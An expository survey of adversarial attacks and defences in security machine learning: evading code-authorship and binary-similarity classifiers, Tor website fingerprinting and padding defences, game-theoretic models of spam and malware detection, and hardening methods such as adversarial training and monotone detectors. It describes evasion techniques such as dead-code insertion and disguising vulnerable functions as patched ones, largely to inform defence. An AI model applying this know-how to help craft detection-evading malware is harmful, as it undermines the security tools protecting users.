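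Software that disguises who wrote a program can protect an anonymous developer or frame an innocent one. A malware author could rewrite a program until the classifier attributes it to a particular rival. Even a developer who only wants to hide may cast suspicion on someone else, because the classifier always attributes the code to somebody. Quiring and colleagues also caution that misleading a classifier doesn't make a developer anonymous, because anonymity requires a group of developers who all look equally likely to have written the code.

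### Matching compiled functions

The same source code can produce very different machine code, depending on the compiler and its settings. Binary similarity models are designed to detect when two compiled functions came from the same source. A typical model turns each function into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Analysts can use these models to check a new program against functions from known malware, or to search a company's software for a library function with a known flaw.

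Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*, distinguish two goals for an attacker. Let $\text{sim}$ be the model's similarity score, $f$ the original function and $f'$ an altered version that behaves the same. An untargeted attack makes the function unrecognisable:

$$\text{sim}(f,f')\le\tau_U$$

A targeted attack makes it resemble a chosen function $g$, such as one on a list of trusted code:

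$$\text{sim}(f',g)\ge\tau_T$$

The researchers inserted instructions behind conditions that are never true, so the added code never ran. Processors have thousands of instruction variants, so the best black-box version of the attack concentrates on instructions similar to those that have already improved the score. The thresholds $\tau_U$ and $\tau_T$ define success.

| Model | Targeted success, best attack | Untargeted success, best attack |
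|---|---|---|
| Gemini (unrelated to Google's chatbot) | 37% | 54% |
| GMN | 60% | 94% |
| SAFE | 83% | 91% |

Hiding a function was easier than making it look like a particular other function, but the black-box attacker could make unlimited queries. The false conditions were also not disguised, so a defender who removes dead code might remove the edits too. Surviving such clean-up is one of the constraints on problem-space attacks.

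Which edits work depends heavily on what information the model uses. *Fool Me If You Can* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six models against eight kinds of edit. BinShot reads instructions without using the map of possible jumps between blocks of code. Reordering the blocks cut the share of true matches it found from 97% to 4%. Genius, which does use the map, fell only from 95% to 91%. Another edit, which restructures the map, cut Genius to 28% but had much less effect on BinShot.

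They also made BinShot mistake unrelated functions for a chosen target. With up to 100 added instructions, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time, and successful attacks needed about 15 on average. But it transferred badly to the other five models, which usually still judged more than 85% of the altered pairs correctly. This may be because the attack stopped as soon as BinShot gave the wrong answer, which left the function close to BinShot's decision boundary and perhaps well short of the other models' boundaries.

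An attacker may not need to query the classifier. *Attacking the First-Principle* (Sauger, Marion and colleagues, 2026) describes Kelpie, which needs only the source code of the function to hide and of the one to imitate. Kelpie first gives both functions the same map of jumps by adding blocks of code that never run. It then inserts harmless instructions until the mix of instructions in each block resembles the target's. On average, 40% of the altered functions matched the target and no longer matched the original, ranging from 25% for the most resistant of eight models to 74% for the least. This test is stricter than that of Capozzi and colleagues, in which a targeted attack could succeed even if the function still resembled its original. A standard code obfuscator stopped some functions from matching their originals but almost never made them match the target.

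In the most worrying test, Kelpie disguised 60 functions with known security flaws as their repaired versions. The eight models accepted 24–35% of them as repaired. These figures need care because two of the models barely distinguished flawed from repaired functions before the attack, with accuracies of 62% and 64% where guessing would give 50%. But Vulseeker, a ninth model built to find such flaws, made no mistakes before the attack and still accepted 26% of the disguised functions.

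Adversarial training had mixed results. It cut Kelpie's success rate against GMN in a search test from 39% to about 5%. A second model learned to recognise the original functions but still often matched the targets too, and a third became much worse at telling functions apart.

### How traffic reveals a website

Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, encrypts traffic and sends it through a chain of relays, so someone watching the user's Wi-Fi or internet provider can't read the packets or see where they end up. On many encrypted connections, packet sizes give clues to what the user is loading. Tor pads its packets to the same size, but their number, direction and timing still form a pattern. A short text page may arrive in one burst, while a news site with dozens of pictures produces many.

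In website fingerprinting, an observer visits sites of interest through Tor, records the traffic and trains a classifier on it. One well-known attack, Deep Fingerprinting, represents each visit as a sequence of +1s and −1s marking each packet's direction. It identified about 98% of visits in a test with 95 sites.

That test assumed the user visited only those 95 sites. In practice, most visits are to other sites, so false alarms limit observers just as they limit malware detectors.

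With web traffic, the user alters the data and the classifier belongs to the attacker. Users can add dummy packets or delay real ones, but they can't remove packets the page needs, much as an intruder hiding from a network detector has to keep the attack working. Users also need a cooperating relay to alter the incoming traffic.

### Padding and adversarial defences

The simplest padding defences send packets at a fixed rate whatever the user is doing, which hides most of the pattern but slows traffic and wastes bandwidth. Others reduce this overhead by adding dummy packets at random or filling suspicious gaps. Adversarial defences choose the changes most likely to fool a neural network, which should require fewer dummy packets.

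Mathews, Holland and colleagues (2023) compared many of these defences in *SoK: A Critical Evaluation of Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defenses*. The table gives their figures for every defence except Dolos, which they didn't test. The Dolos figures come from its developers, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-time Defense against Website Fingerprinting Attacks*.

| Defence | Method | Extra traffic | Extra delay | Visits still identified |
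|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamaraw | Fixed sending rate | 328% | 242% | 17% |
| WTF-PAD | Dummy packets in long gaps | 64% | 0% | 94% |
| FRONT | Random dummy packets, mostly early in the visit | 48% | 0% | 82% |
| TrafficSliver | Traffic split between several routes | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Mockingbird | Adversarial, calculated for each visit | 58% | 0% | 62% |
| BLANKET | Adversarial, calculated in advance | 20% | 411% | 90% |
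| Dolos | Adversarial, calculated in advance with a secret | 30% | None added | Up to 6% |

The results come from several datasets, so small differences between them mean little. TrafficSliver's result applies only to an observer who runs one of the entry relays. Someone watching the user's only internet connection can see all the routes and reassemble the traffic.

### Two problems for adversarial defences

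A malware author can often test a program against the detector before using it, but a Tor user can't test a defence against the observer's classifier, because the observer chooses the classifier and can train it after learning how the defence works. Tor's code is public, so an observer can run the defence on their own website visits and train the classifier on the labelled traffic.

In *Mockingbird*, Rahman, Imani and colleagues (2019) found that ordinary adversarial changes failed against this kind of retraining because the classifier learned their predictable pattern. Mockingbird therefore gradually changes the traffic to resemble that of a randomly chosen visit, switching to another several times along the way. Against retrained classifiers, this cut accuracy from 98% to 42–58%. A later attack that also used timing raised it to 62%.

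Mockingbird also needs the traffic from the whole visit before it can calculate the changes, and by then the observer has already recorded that traffic. Reusing changes from an earlier visit helps little. When Shan and colleagues applied changes from one visit to another visit to the same site, the changes protected the second visit only 18% of the time.

Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2020), in *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations*, avoid this problem with the method now known as BLANKET. They look for a single change $\delta$ that misleads the classifier $f$ on as many sample visits $x$ as possible:

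$$f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)$$

BLANKET disguises web traffic with a change, $\delta$, that works on every visit, so a relay can apply it to live traffic without knowing what comes next. In the original tests, this cut classifiers' accuracy by 90% while adding 10% more traffic. But a change that works on every visit is also easy for a classifier to learn. When Mathews and colleagues tested BLANKET, their classifiers identified 90% of visits. BLANKET also delayed traffic so much that a two-second page load would take about ten seconds.

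Dolos tries to solve both problems. It calculates a schedule of dummy packets for each website in advance, which takes 19 seconds on a graphics card. The user's secret key determines which of 400,000 other websites the traffic should resemble to a neural network. An observer can run Dolos too, but without the user's key they will almost certainly train a classifier on the wrong disguise. Training on many keys barely helped the observer.

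The observers in these tests used only the packets' directions, but newer attacks also use timing. Robust Fingerprinting, for example, counts the packets sent and received in windows of 10–60 milliseconds, so it depends less on their exact order. Another limitation of Dolos is that it has to prepare a schedule for each site and update it when the site or the network changes a lot.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

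*Lightening the Load* (2025) concludes that later attacks have usually defeated defences that lack a mathematical guarantee, including FRONT. *Local Order Matters* (2026) presents an attack on FRONT that trains on an ordinary processor, so attacks do not always need expensive hardware.

A defence can guarantee a limit on any classifier's accuracy by making several websites produce identical traffic. If four equally popular sites look the same, no classifier can pick the right one more than 25% of the time, however much it is retrained. But if one of the four receives 90% of the visits, an observer who always guesses that site will be right 90% of the time. The defence therefore has to group sites by popularity as well as by how similar their traffic is.

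In *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses*, Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues (2026) use a different random defence for each connection. Their software generates small programs that add or delay packets, simulates them, and keeps those that meet limits on traffic and delay. An observer can't train on the exact program a user will get, but can train on many others made the same way. In simulations, these defences performed about as well as the best practical alternatives. The VPN provider Mullvad has offered them as an option for a year, and thousands of people use them daily. Pulls and colleagues left adversarial defences out of their comparison, partly because researchers had typically tested such defences against observers who didn't adapt.

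Splitting traffic has become less reliable too. Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, summarises a 2026 test in which users had several tabs open. Against TrafficSliver, a defence that splits traffic, two older attacks scored about 0.4 on a precision measure where 1 is perfect, while a new one called DEMUX scored 0.94. Stronger padding still helps. According to Lantern, a padding defence called Chameleon held four attacks below 27% accuracy, but it more than doubled the traffic.

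The observer's results may be inflated as well. Most studies train and test classifiers on visits by automated scripts. Song and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Lantern, found that attacks with about 99% accuracy on scripted visits had less than 10% accuracy on real people's traffic. This gap protects users only until observers collect better training data. In the same study, an attack trained on browsing by people and by the language model Claude reached 76% accuracy, even without being given the point where each page visit began. Lantern reports that TrafficSliver reduced this to 59% and FRONT to 71%.

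## What does game theory say about detectors and evaders?

Someone who watches Tor traffic can study a published defence and then retrain a classifier to counter it. A malware author can buy an antivirus product and test files against it. In both cases, the side that moves second can respond to the other's move. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations like these, where each side's best choice depends on the other's.

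A game has players, the moves open to each, an order of play, and payoffs, which are what each player gains or loses from every combination of moves. Here the defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker chooses how to alter malicious objects. The defender loses from missed attacks and false positives. The attacker gains when an object gets through and loses from having to alter it. These payoffs conflict but aren't exact opposites, because a false positive hurts the defender and usually doesn't benefit the attacker.

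### A filter that expects added words

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, applied this idea to naive Bayes spam filters. Suppose a message scores $G$ above the filter's threshold. Each possible change $i$, such as adding an innocent word, lowers the score by $g_i$ and costs the spammer $c_i$. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes $S$ that gets the message through:

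$$\min_S\sum_{i\in S}c_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in S}g_i\ge G$$

If even the set of changes with the lowest penalty outweighs the value of a delivered message, the spammer doesn't change the message. In the tests, a delivery was worth 20 and each added word carried a penalty of 1, so the spammer would add up to 20 words.

The filter then anticipates this. When a message $x'$ arrives, the filter works out which spam messages the spammer would have turned into $x'$ and adds up their probabilities:

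$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

Here $A(x)$ is what the spammer sends in place of $x$. If a message barely passes and would fail without the word "syntax", the filter counts the version without it as evidence that the message is disguised spam.

The table shows how many of 481 spam messages each filter missed. The legitimate mail was 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list.

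| What the spammer does | Missed by naive Bayes | Missed by the filter that anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Adds words at a fixed price each | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The filter that anticipated attacks almost neutralized those that added words. It blocked at most one legitimate message, while naive Bayes blocked two.

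These results assume that the spammer knows the filter's weights but doesn't realise that the filter has adapted. They also assume that the filter is given the spammer's costs and the value of a delivery. The spammer's ignorance of the adaptation matters a lot, because the formula counts only the lowest-cost disguise of each message. If a spammer added a few more innocent words than necessary, the message would no longer be a lowest-cost disguise, and the filter would fall back on the ordinary naive Bayes verdict and accept it.

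### Does the contest ever settle?

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If a detector and its attackers reached one, the arms race would stop.

When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep taking turns, the two never reached an equilibrium. Innocent words that spammers used in one round became common in spam, so the filter stopped counting them as evidence of legitimate mail. Spammers then dropped those words, and a filter trained on the next round's mail counted them as evidence of legitimate mail again.

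Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, ran a similar contest with Windows malware, and it settled. They attacked a random forest with MAB-Malware, retrained it on the successful samples, and repeated this for three to five rounds, until the attack found almost nothing new. Before retraining, 77–96% of the malware in three families evaded the detector. After one round, the evasion rate was still 90% for one family, but by the end it was 0–1.9% for all three. Their detector kept the attack samples from every earlier round, while the spam filter learned only from the latest mail, which probably explains why the spam contest kept cycling and this one didn't.

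However, it settled against only one attack tool, and an attacker who switched to another would start a new contest. Each family also had only 250 malicious samples for training, tuning and testing combined.

Costs can also lead an attacker and defender to stop changing their strategies. Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton's *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning* models an attacker who moves first and a defender who retrains after seeing the altered data. The more the attacker changes an object, the less profit it yields. In a simulation with six artificial features, an attacker who changed nothing earned 0.19 per object on average. This rose to 0.50 when changes were free, but only to 0.20 when they had a modest cost, so the attacker had little reason to make them.

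### Moving first or moving together

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, make the defender go first, which suits cases such as Cylance and Magika, where attackers could get hold of the model. If $w$ stands for the classifier's weights and $r$ for the attacker's response, the defender solves

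$$\min_w L_D(w,r^*(w))\quad\text{where}\quad r^*(w)=\arg\min_r L_A(w,r)$$

$L_D$ and $L_A$ are the defender's and attacker's losses. The defender looks for the classifier that works best after the attacker has reacted to it, rather than the one that works best on today's data.

When both sides move simultaneously, the defender looks for a Nash equilibrium. According to Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, playing one makes sense only if neither player sees the other's move, both know all the payoffs, both act rationally, and there is only one equilibrium. If the players choose different equilibria, the result can be arbitrarily bad for either. An attacker who can probe the filter breaks the first condition. The Stackelberg form doesn't need that condition or a single equilibrium, but it still assumes that the attacker responds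 rationally and that the defender knows the attacker's costs.

Both kinds of filter did better than ordinary ones on real mail. The researchers trained them on 400 old messages and tested them on later mail from four collections. In comparisons with a statistically significant difference, the best Stackelberg filter beat ordinary logistic regression 57 times and lost 5 times. It beat the simultaneous-play filter 16 times and lost 14 times, so the order of play made little difference here. Mail changes over the years for many reasons, so these results don't prove that spammers behaved as the models assume.

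Preparing for an attack also lowers performance if no attack comes. On an email provider's data, ordinary logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.957 against passive senders and 0.912 against senders who played the equilibrium. The equilibrium filter scored about 0.925 against both. It lost 0.033 without an attack and gained 0.013 under one, so its average score would be higher only if senders attacked in this way more than about 70% of the time. On two of the other three datasets, the gain was much larger relative to the loss.

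Stackelberg problems are very hard to solve in general. Brückner and Scheffer made theirs manageable by assuming that every possible list of features matches some real email, which avoids the inverse feature-mapping problem. That assumption may be tolerable for spam but not for programs.

### Keeping the choice of detector secret

A defender who has to move first can still hide part of the move by choosing between detectors at random. Suppose a vendor has two detectors, A and B. An evasion built for one of them succeeds 90% of the time against it and 20% of the time against the other. If the vendor always uses A, the attacker builds for A and succeeds 90% of the time. If the vendor secretly tosses a fair coin for each file, the attacker succeeds

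$$\tfrac12(0.9)+\tfrac12(0.2)=0.55$$

of the time, whichever detector the evasion targets. Now let a success be worth 1 and an attempt cost 0.6. The table gives the attacker's expected profit.

| Attacker's choice | Vendor always uses A | Vendor always uses B | Secret even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build for A | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| Build for B | −0.40 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Don't attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

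The attacker's best response to the mix is not to attack, even though more than half of the attempts would succeed. The mix doesn't have to be exactly even, since any share for A between about 43% and 57% makes both attacks unprofitable.

The result can fail in two ways. First, an evasion that works 70% of the time against both detectors earns the attacker 0.10 against any mix, so if such evasions are easy to find, the vendor gains nothing by mixing. Second, most of the 0.6 may come from building the file, in which case sending it again adds little. If evading A and evading B are independent, resubmitting the same file with a new coin toss raises the chance of at least one success from 55% to about 74%. With unlimited submissions, that chance reaches 92%, which is slightly worse for the vendor than using A alone. A vendor could prevent this by tossing the coin once per customer instead of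 once per file.

### When does randomising help?

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) gives a general solution for the best mix of two classifiers against an attacker who first learns to imitate them by observing their decisions, then attacks one.

For a targeted attack, they assume that the attacker needs only one object to get through and always finds one that fools the chosen classifier. The object also fools the other classifier unless the two disagree about it. If they disagree on a share $\Delta$ of objects and the defender uses the attacked classifier with probability $p$, the attack succeeds with probability

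$$p+(1-p)(1-\Delta)=1-\Delta+p\Delta$$

The attacker targets whichever classifier the defender uses more often, so the defender should use each one half the time. The attack then succeeds with probability $1-\Delta/2$.

This is a small gain if the classifiers are good. Two classifiers that are each wrong 2% of the time can disagree on at most 4% of objects, which leaves the attacker at least a 98% chance. The formula also implies that less accurate classifiers are safer, because they have more room to disagree. Vorobeychik and Li don't recommend using less accurate classifiers, and take this result as a sign that the model of purely targeted attacks is too narrow. The formula may also be too pessimistic, because it measures disagreement on ordinary objects. Detectors that agree on almost all ordinary files can still often disagree on a file altered to fool one of them, as in the example with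 90% and 20%.

Indiscriminate attacks, such as most spam, affect a broad class of objects at once. In the simplest version of the model, an attack spoils a share $f$ of all verdicts whichever classifier is in use, and a classifier with error rate $\varepsilon$ ends up with the error rate

$$\varepsilon+f(1-\varepsilon)$$

With $f=30\%$, a classifier that normally errs 2% of the time errs 31.4% of the time. Mixing it evenly with one that normally errs 6% of the time raises the error rate to 32.8%, so the defender should usually use only the more accurate classifier. Randomising can still help if the less accurate classifier is much harder to attack, because the attacker may then target that one.

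### Randomised malware detectors under attack

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested several defences that switch between models or replace them over time. On three sets of Android and Windows data, an attacker who saw only the detector's verdicts evaded the defences 69–90% of the time on average, usually within 150 queries. The attacks changed lists of features rather than the programs themselves, so the results don't show how many working programs would have evaded detection.

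They also submitted each successful sample 100 times, and it got through every time against all but one of the defences. The switching made almost no difference to the attacker, either because the models were too alike or because the defence rarely switched.

The exception was *StratDef* (2022), which Rashid and Such had designed. One version uses a Stackelberg game to calculate its mix of models. It measures how often each attack evades each model and records the results in a payoff table. A second table covers legitimate users, whose payoff is the model's accuracy. A solver then computes the probability of using each model, and the detector draws one at random for each file. StratDef was among the hardest defences to evade, but samples that evaded it once did so again in 53–100% of repeats on average, depending on the data and the attack.

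### Can a vendor use these models?

A vendor would first have to know the attacker's payoffs. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate how hard it was for spammers to change their messages by tuning a spam filter on the most recent mail available. The setting for this difficulty made almost no difference to the filter's results on that mail, but it did affect results on later mail. They used the values that generally did best on the recent mail, but concluded that the setting is hard to estimate without labelled examples of later mail or extra knowledge about the spammers.

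The Stackelberg and simultaneous-play spam filters both treat all senders, including legitimate ones, as a single player. A real mail provider faces both mass spammers and a few people who want to reach one particular employee, and Vorobeychik and Li's results imply opposite defenses against the two. *StratDef* can calculate a separate mix for each type of attacker, but a vendor would have to know which type it was facing.

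Real players don't take regular turns either. A card fraudster gets feedback much sooner than the bank does, so the fraudster can make many moves for each one the bank makes. Retraining is also slow and expensive. Calculating the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as training an ordinary filter, and the benefit shrank as the training set grew towards 3,200 messages, far fewer than the millions of files antivirus vendors train on.

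Attackers also don't always play well. Phishers blur logos, and malware authors paste in text that may never have fooled anything. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that standard game theory gives no guidance on playing against an opponent who doesn't play optimally. They also thought computing an equilibrium would usually be hopeless. Even five yes-or-no features give 32 possible objects and about 4.3 billion ways to label them, and each labelling is a possible move for the defender.

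None of these studies documents a detector in everyday use that sets its rules by calculating an equilibrium. *StratDef* is a research prototype, and the spam filters ran only on stored mail.

The models are more useful for explaining why some defences last longer than others. A defence can be worthwhile without stopping every evasion if evading it costs more than it earns, but it quickly loses its value if attackers can get round it for free. Kantarcioglu and colleagues give the example of spam filters based on a message's words, which needed constant adjustment because spammers could easily change the words. Checking the sender's internet address and stopping home computers from sending mail directly forced spammers to make more expensive changes. They credit these measures with reducing spam's share of all email in 2005.

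## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The most widely tested defence against evasion is adversarial training. The defender attacks their own classifier and adds the successful samples, correctly labelled, to its training data. In its standard form, training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ measures its error on a sample with true label $y$, and $\Delta(x)$ contains the altered versions of $x$ that an attacker could produce. The inner step finds the version that causes the largest error, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. The defender has to choose $\Delta$, and how well the defence works depends largely on whether that choice matches what real attackers do.

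### Realistic and unrealistic attack samples

Image researchers usually let $\Delta$ contain every change too small for a person to notice, and search it with gradients. This takes little computation, but for malware it usually produces lists of numbers that no working program could produce. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether such samples can still help protect a classifier. The table shows how often classifiers correctly classified realistic attack samples.

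| Task and realistic attack | No hardening | Hardened with unrealistic samples | Hardened with realistic samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware, altered working programs | 76% | 77% | 95% |
| Traffic of the Neris botnet, changes that obey network rules | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets, words replaced with synonyms | 12% | 19% | 43% |

Unrealistic samples worked for botnet detection because the realistic and gradient attacks both mainly changed the same feature, the amount of data sent from one port. For malware, the realistic attack moved a file's features, on average, 42 times the distance to the nearest benign file. The gradient attack moved them only 2% of that distance, mostly in a different direction. Using four times as many unrealistic samples made no difference.

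The malware classifier was a random forest, which has no gradients, so the researchers computed the gradient-based samples on a neural network. Using a different model may have made those samples less useful, but samples from a genetic search, which needs no gradients, didn't help either.

Realistic samples didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary files, but they took far longer to make than gradient samples. At the measured speeds, making 1,500 altered programs takes about 19 hours, while making 1,500 gradient samples takes three seconds.

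### Training on edits that attackers can make

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) applied this lesson to a type of model used in a commercial antivirus product. The model reads a sandbox report listing the files, registry keys, commands and Windows functions that a program used. The paper's method, AutoRobust, trains a software agent to edit these reports. The agent can add any entry and replace most names, such as file names, but it can't remove entries or replace Windows functions, since that might break the malware. After each round of attacks, AutoRobust retrains the model on the edited reports.

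Before hardening, the agent evaded the model with 74% of malware when it could make 1,000 edits and 80% when it could make 2,000. After 15 rounds of hardening, a newly trained agent succeeded 0% of the time with 1,000 edits and 1.6% with 2,000. Gradient-based adversarial training left attack success at about 72%. Accuracy on unaltered reports was about 99% throughout.

Editing reports instead of programs made this practical. The researchers estimated that running every altered program would have taken about seven years on their equipment, compared with 45 hours for the reports. They manually checked only a handful of real executions to confirm that the edits were possible. The malware also came from just three families and ran without an internet connection, so the task may have been easier than the one a vendor faces.

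Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call a model $p$-robust if the best possible attacker with a given set of edits fails with probability $p$. Nobody knows what the best attacker is, so the 0% result means that a trained agent found no evasion, not that none exists. It also doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the source code and can remove entries.

Hardening also made Windows functions more important to the model, which at first had depended heavily on easily renamed file entries. In a version that also identified the malware family, Windows functions became the most important category. A defender could aim for this from the start by using only features that the malware needs to work. For example, ransomware can rename its own files but still has to read and overwrite the victim's. But backup and encryption software does this too, so a detector limited to such features may raise more false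 alarms.

### When the attacker gets new material

REPLICANT, the Android attack that learns when to add benign code and when to query the detector, can also harden detectors. McFadden and colleagues gave it full knowledge of seven detectors and retrained each detector for 15 rounds on the samples REPLICANT produced. They then tested the detectors against new REPLICANT agents and against the 2020 transplantation attack, which always adds the code that lowers the detector's score most.

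| Detector | F1 in the first month, before and after hardening | REPLICANT's success after hardening | Transplantation attack's success after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.83, 0.82 | 2% | 4% |
| DREBIN's linear model | 0.82, 0.74 | 10% | 10% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.79, 0.61 | 9% | 9% |
| HCC, a neural network | 0.82, 0.82 | 18% | 51% |
| Average of all seven | 0.80, 0.75 | 10% | 16% |

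The random forest became very robust and lost almost no accuracy, while the F1 score of Sec-SVM, which already limited the size of its weights, fell by 0.18. HCC kept its accuracy but remained easy to evade with an attack it hadn't been trained on.

The protection also depended on the attacker having the same benign code as the defender. In another test, the researchers hardened the detectors with only half of the available code fragments. REPLICANT's success rate was 9% when it used the same half and 91% when it could use all of them. A real attacker can collect new fragments from any app store.

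Regular retraining can undo the hardening too. When the detectors learned from 400 newly labelled apps a month, attack success rose from almost zero to 19%. Adding a round of REPLICANT attacks to each monthly update kept attack success at 0.6%, and accuracy was nearly the same as with ordinary retraining. However, the attackers in this test used a fixed strategy and didn't learn from the updated detectors.

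### Image-recognition defences on a drifting detector

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested a Windows malware detector designed to cope with concept drift. The detector converts each program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Each month it retrains on 500 recent labelled samples and a fixed set of older ones, while learning to represent both sets similarly.

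The researchers used two attacks. A gradient attack made small changes to the picture's pixels, whether or not any program could produce the result. MalGuise altered real programs by routing some of their function calls through added code that has no other effect. The table shows averages over five months and three false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%.

| Attack samples used in training | Success of larger pixel changes | Success of MalGuise | Malware detected without an attack | Hours per monthly update |
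|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% | 70% | 0.24 |
| Small pixel changes | 76% | 14% | 67% | 0.90 |
| Larger pixel changes | 12% | 10% | 58% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, recent programs only | 100% | 5% | 70% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, recent and older programs | 100% | 3% | 31% | 18.40 |

Training on small pixel changes cut the success rate of equally small changes from 100% to 3%, but larger ones still usually succeeded. Neither kind of pixel training reliably protected against MalGuise, and training on MalGuise didn't protect against pixel changes. The MalGuise results matter most to a vendor, because an attacker can't submit an image to an antivirus product. By that measure, training on altered versions of only the recent programs was the best choice, and it had little downside and barely affected detection.

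MalGuise was not a severe test of this detector, though. It evaded the undefended picture model only 13% of the time, compared with more than 90% for MalConv, which reads bytes directly. Li and colleagues suggest that MalGuise's small, local changes have little effect on a network that detects large patterns. An attack designed for pictures of programs might succeed much more often.

### Scores that additions can't lower

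Adversarial training leaves open the possibility that some untested combination of benign code will work. A *monotone* classifier rules this out by design. If $S$ is a program's set of features and $o$ is any set of added features, its score $f$ satisfies

$$f(S\cup o)\ge f(S)$$

so adding innocent words, strings or permissions can never turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. In a linear classifier, this means that no feature has a negative weight. Any detector that withstands every possible addition must have verdicts with this property, because a single addition that flipped a verdict to benign would be an evasion.

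The drawback of a monotone malware detector is that it can't count harmless features in a program's favour. If a legitimate messaging app and a piece of spyware request the same permissions, the app's ordinary features can't lower its malware score. In 2018, Incer and colleagues reported that a monotone detector lost about 13% of its detection rate.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, who also worked on REPLICANT, reduced this drawback in *More Is Never Less* (2026) with a detector called MalSets. A text model turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, and a small neural network converts that list into 200 signals. For each signal, the detector keeps only the highest value produced by any feature. It then adds up the 200 values using weights that can't be negative.

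Suppose there were only two signals, and an app's features produced $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.2, 0.4)$. The detector would keep the highest value of each signal, $(0.9, 0.4)$. If an attacker added a feature with the signals $(0, 0.8)$, the detector would keep $(0.9, 0.8)$, and the score could only stay the same or rise. The network that produces the signals can still learn complicated patterns, because only the final step needs restricted weights.

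The researchers trained detectors on Android apps from 2021, updated them monthly with 400 new labels, and measured their performance from July 2022 to December 2024.

| Kind of detector | F1 without the restriction | F1 when monotone |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN's linear model | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| MalSets design | 0.48 | 0.38 |

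All the scores are low because the apps changed so much over this period. MalSets still lost a fifth of its F1 score, but it started from a better design and finished with about the same score as ordinary trees and neural networks. None of the five attacks evaded any monotone detector, even when the attacker knew the whole model and could add 100 code fragments. Without the monotone restriction, the strongest attack evaded the MalSets design 96.5% of the time.

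Part of the improvement came from letting the detector use every feature instead of a fixed list of 10,000. A monotone detector must score a benign app at least as high as any malware whose visible features the app also contains, so it can't flag that malware without also flagging the app. With the fixed list, this affected 32% of malware, because the features that distinguished it from benign apps weren't on the list. With every feature visible, it affected 3%.

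Monotonicity is less clearly worthwhile if the defender can retrain on attack samples. When an attacker altered all malware just enough to evade detection, and some of the altered apps entered the monthly updates, the unrestricted design scored 0.37 and MalSets 0.38. When the attacker kept adding code until the detector's confidence was too high for the app to be selected for labelling, the unrestricted design fell to 0.30, while MalSets stayed at 0.38.

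The guarantee covers only additions, but DroidBreaker also hides features, which could lower a monotone score. Herzog and colleagues note that monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoning. Windows detectors pose another difficulty because some of their features are proportions, which can fall even when an attacker only adds material. For example, appending text to a program lowers the share of its bytes that are machine code.

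### Guarantees based on majority votes

Certifiable detectors, such as most of those in *EXE-Bench*, guarantee the same verdict after small enough changes to a file. In one method, a form of *smoothing*, the detector labels each chunk of the file separately and uses the majority label as its verdict. Suppose it splits a 1.6 MB program into 16 chunks of 100 KB and labels 12 of them malicious. An attacker who overwrites one continuous patch of up to 100 KB can alter at most two chunks. Even if both labels change, at least 10 of the 16 chunks are still labelled malicious, so the verdict stays the same.

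In general, if $m$ of $n$ chunks vote "malicious" and the attacker can touch at most $k$, the verdict is certain to hold when

$$m-k>\frac n2$$

The example would survive changes to three chunks, but changing four could produce a tie. An attacker who can alter the whole file, for example by packing it, can change all 16 chunks, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Appending data defeats the vote without changing any original chunk. If the attacker adds nine harmless chunks, only 12 of 25 votes are "malicious". GAMMA's added sections worked the same way. Inserting data near the start can also shift all later bytes into different chunks.

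A defender could stop harmless chunks from outvoting malicious ones by flagging a file if any chunk looks malicious. This rule is monotone when the attacker only appends whole chunks, but it raises the false positive rate. If each harmless chunk independently has a 0.1% chance of looking malicious, the rule wrongly flags about 1.6% of harmless programs with 16 chunks and 63% of those with 1,000.

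### Several detectors in a row

Vendors often argue that an attack on one model won't defeat a whole product. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* by building a detector with three layers. The first checks signatures and a list of known harmless files. The second classifies the file's contents with decision trees. The third records the program's behaviour in an emulator that imitates Windows, then classifies the record with a neural network.

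Secret signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks, but only about 25% when the attacker knew the signatures and avoided material that matched them. Products often store signatures on the customer's computer, where an attacker can extract them.

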